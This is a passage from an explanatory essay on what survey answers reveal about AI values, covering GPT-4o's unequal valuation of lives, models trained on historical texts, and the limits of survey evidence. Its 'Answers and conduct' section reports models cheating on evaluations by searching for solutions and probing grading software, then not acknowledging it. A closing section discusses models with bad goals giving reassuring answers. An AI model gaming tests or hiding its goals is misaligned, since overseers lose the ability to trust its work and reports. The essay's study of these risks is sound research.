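Here N is the number of lives, a measures how strongly the model responds to that number, and b measures how much it favours that group. Two outcomes with equal utility give an exchange rate between lives in different groups. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The same model might deny this preference if asked directly. Many people also value lives unequally by country, though they usually favour their own.

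Exchange rates of this kind can exaggerate a slight preference. If a is the same for two groups and their values of b differ by 0.7, one life in the favoured group is worth two in the other when a is 1, but about 1,100 when a is 0.1. A model whose preferences depended little on the number of lives would therefore seem to have extreme priorities even if it barely favoured one group.

A model forced to choose also cannot answer that all lives count equally, so a small effect of phrasing could determine its choice. Nguyen and Ahmad found that phrasing and tone can greatly change answers to value questions. However, they did not retest the choices about lives, and noise alone would not easily produce a consistent ranking of countries.

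### Models that learn from old books

Surveys cannot reach people who died before polling began, but researchers can train language models on what those people wrote. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues built *ProgressGym* (2024) from texts spanning nine centuries. They further trained modern models, each on the texts of a single century, partly to test whether AI systems could follow and predict moral change. A model made this way may keep much of what it learned from modern text, so its answers may be modern opinions in old-fashioned language.

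Other teams avoid this problem by training models from scratch only on texts from before a cutoff date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a similar model for Polish texts from before 1918 and also gives the details of Ranke-4B. Tokens are words or parts of words, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

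| Model | Texts | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | books from 1880 to 1914 | 26.5 billion | 0.8 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English texts from before 1913 | 54 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Ranke-4B | several versions, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion | 4 billion |

With models trained on texts from different periods, a historian can ask each model the same question in the same words. The historian can choose a question that no surviving author answered directly and collect thousands of replies to see which opinions the texts make likely. This method can draw on 54 billion tokens of text, more than any scholar could read.

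The models also reproduce the bias of old documents towards free, educated men, so the share of their replies that express an opinion may not match the share of the population that held it. A model trained on everything written before 1913 blends the views of several generations.

Getting answers from these models is also difficult. GPT-1914 imitates the style of its period much better than a modern model does, but it is less coherent. The Polish model only continues a text and was not trained to answer questions. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM to follow instructions, using only words found in historical sources, but text written in old words can still express modern opinions.

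Ranke-4B's latest cutoff is 1946, so researchers could check some of that version's answers against early Gallup polls, such as a 1937 poll on voting for a woman as president. No polls exist to check a model with a cutoff of 1913 or earlier.

### Answers and conduct

A model can give ordinary human answers and still behave differently. The WVS asks whether cheating on taxes is ever justifiable, and a model could answer "never" but cheat on its next task. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found cheating in every one of its capability tests. Some models searched the internet for solutions or probed the software that marked their work. CyberScoop reports that the models did not acknowledge the cheating, and that under half called it wrong when a user challenged them. More capable models were no more likely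 to cheat, and the researchers attributed the behaviour to training methods.

People also don't always act in line with their answers. Many Swedish parents in the 1960s smacked their children without thinking it necessary, and many of Milgram's volunteers were distressed by the orders they obeyed. But centuries of experience give us some idea of what people who condemn cheating will do when nobody is watching. We have no comparable experience with AI systems, and their makers have trained them to give answers that people like.

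### What a small survey distance can rule out

Strange answers would be a reason to examine a model more closely, but they would not prove that it is dangerous. Two small Qwen models gave answers so secular that they fell outside the range of Nguyen and Ahmad's map, yet neither model is powerful enough to endanger anyone.

Ordinary survey answers are only slightly reassuring, because a model with bad goals may have learned what people want to hear. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a powerful model has badly wrong goals, and that it would give ordinary answers 95% of the time if its goals were sound and 90% of the time if they were not. Ordinary answers would then lower the chance of bad goals only from 20% to 19%.

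The surveys are evidence against the fear that AI systems will do harm because they can't tell what people value. Current models can predict those values fairly well, at least for the present day. Yudkowsky and Soares worry instead about what a system will pursue, and a system that pursued only paperclips could also learn to predict survey answers. If value fragility is true, even a small difference on a question nobody thought to ask could matter more than all the differences the surveys measure.
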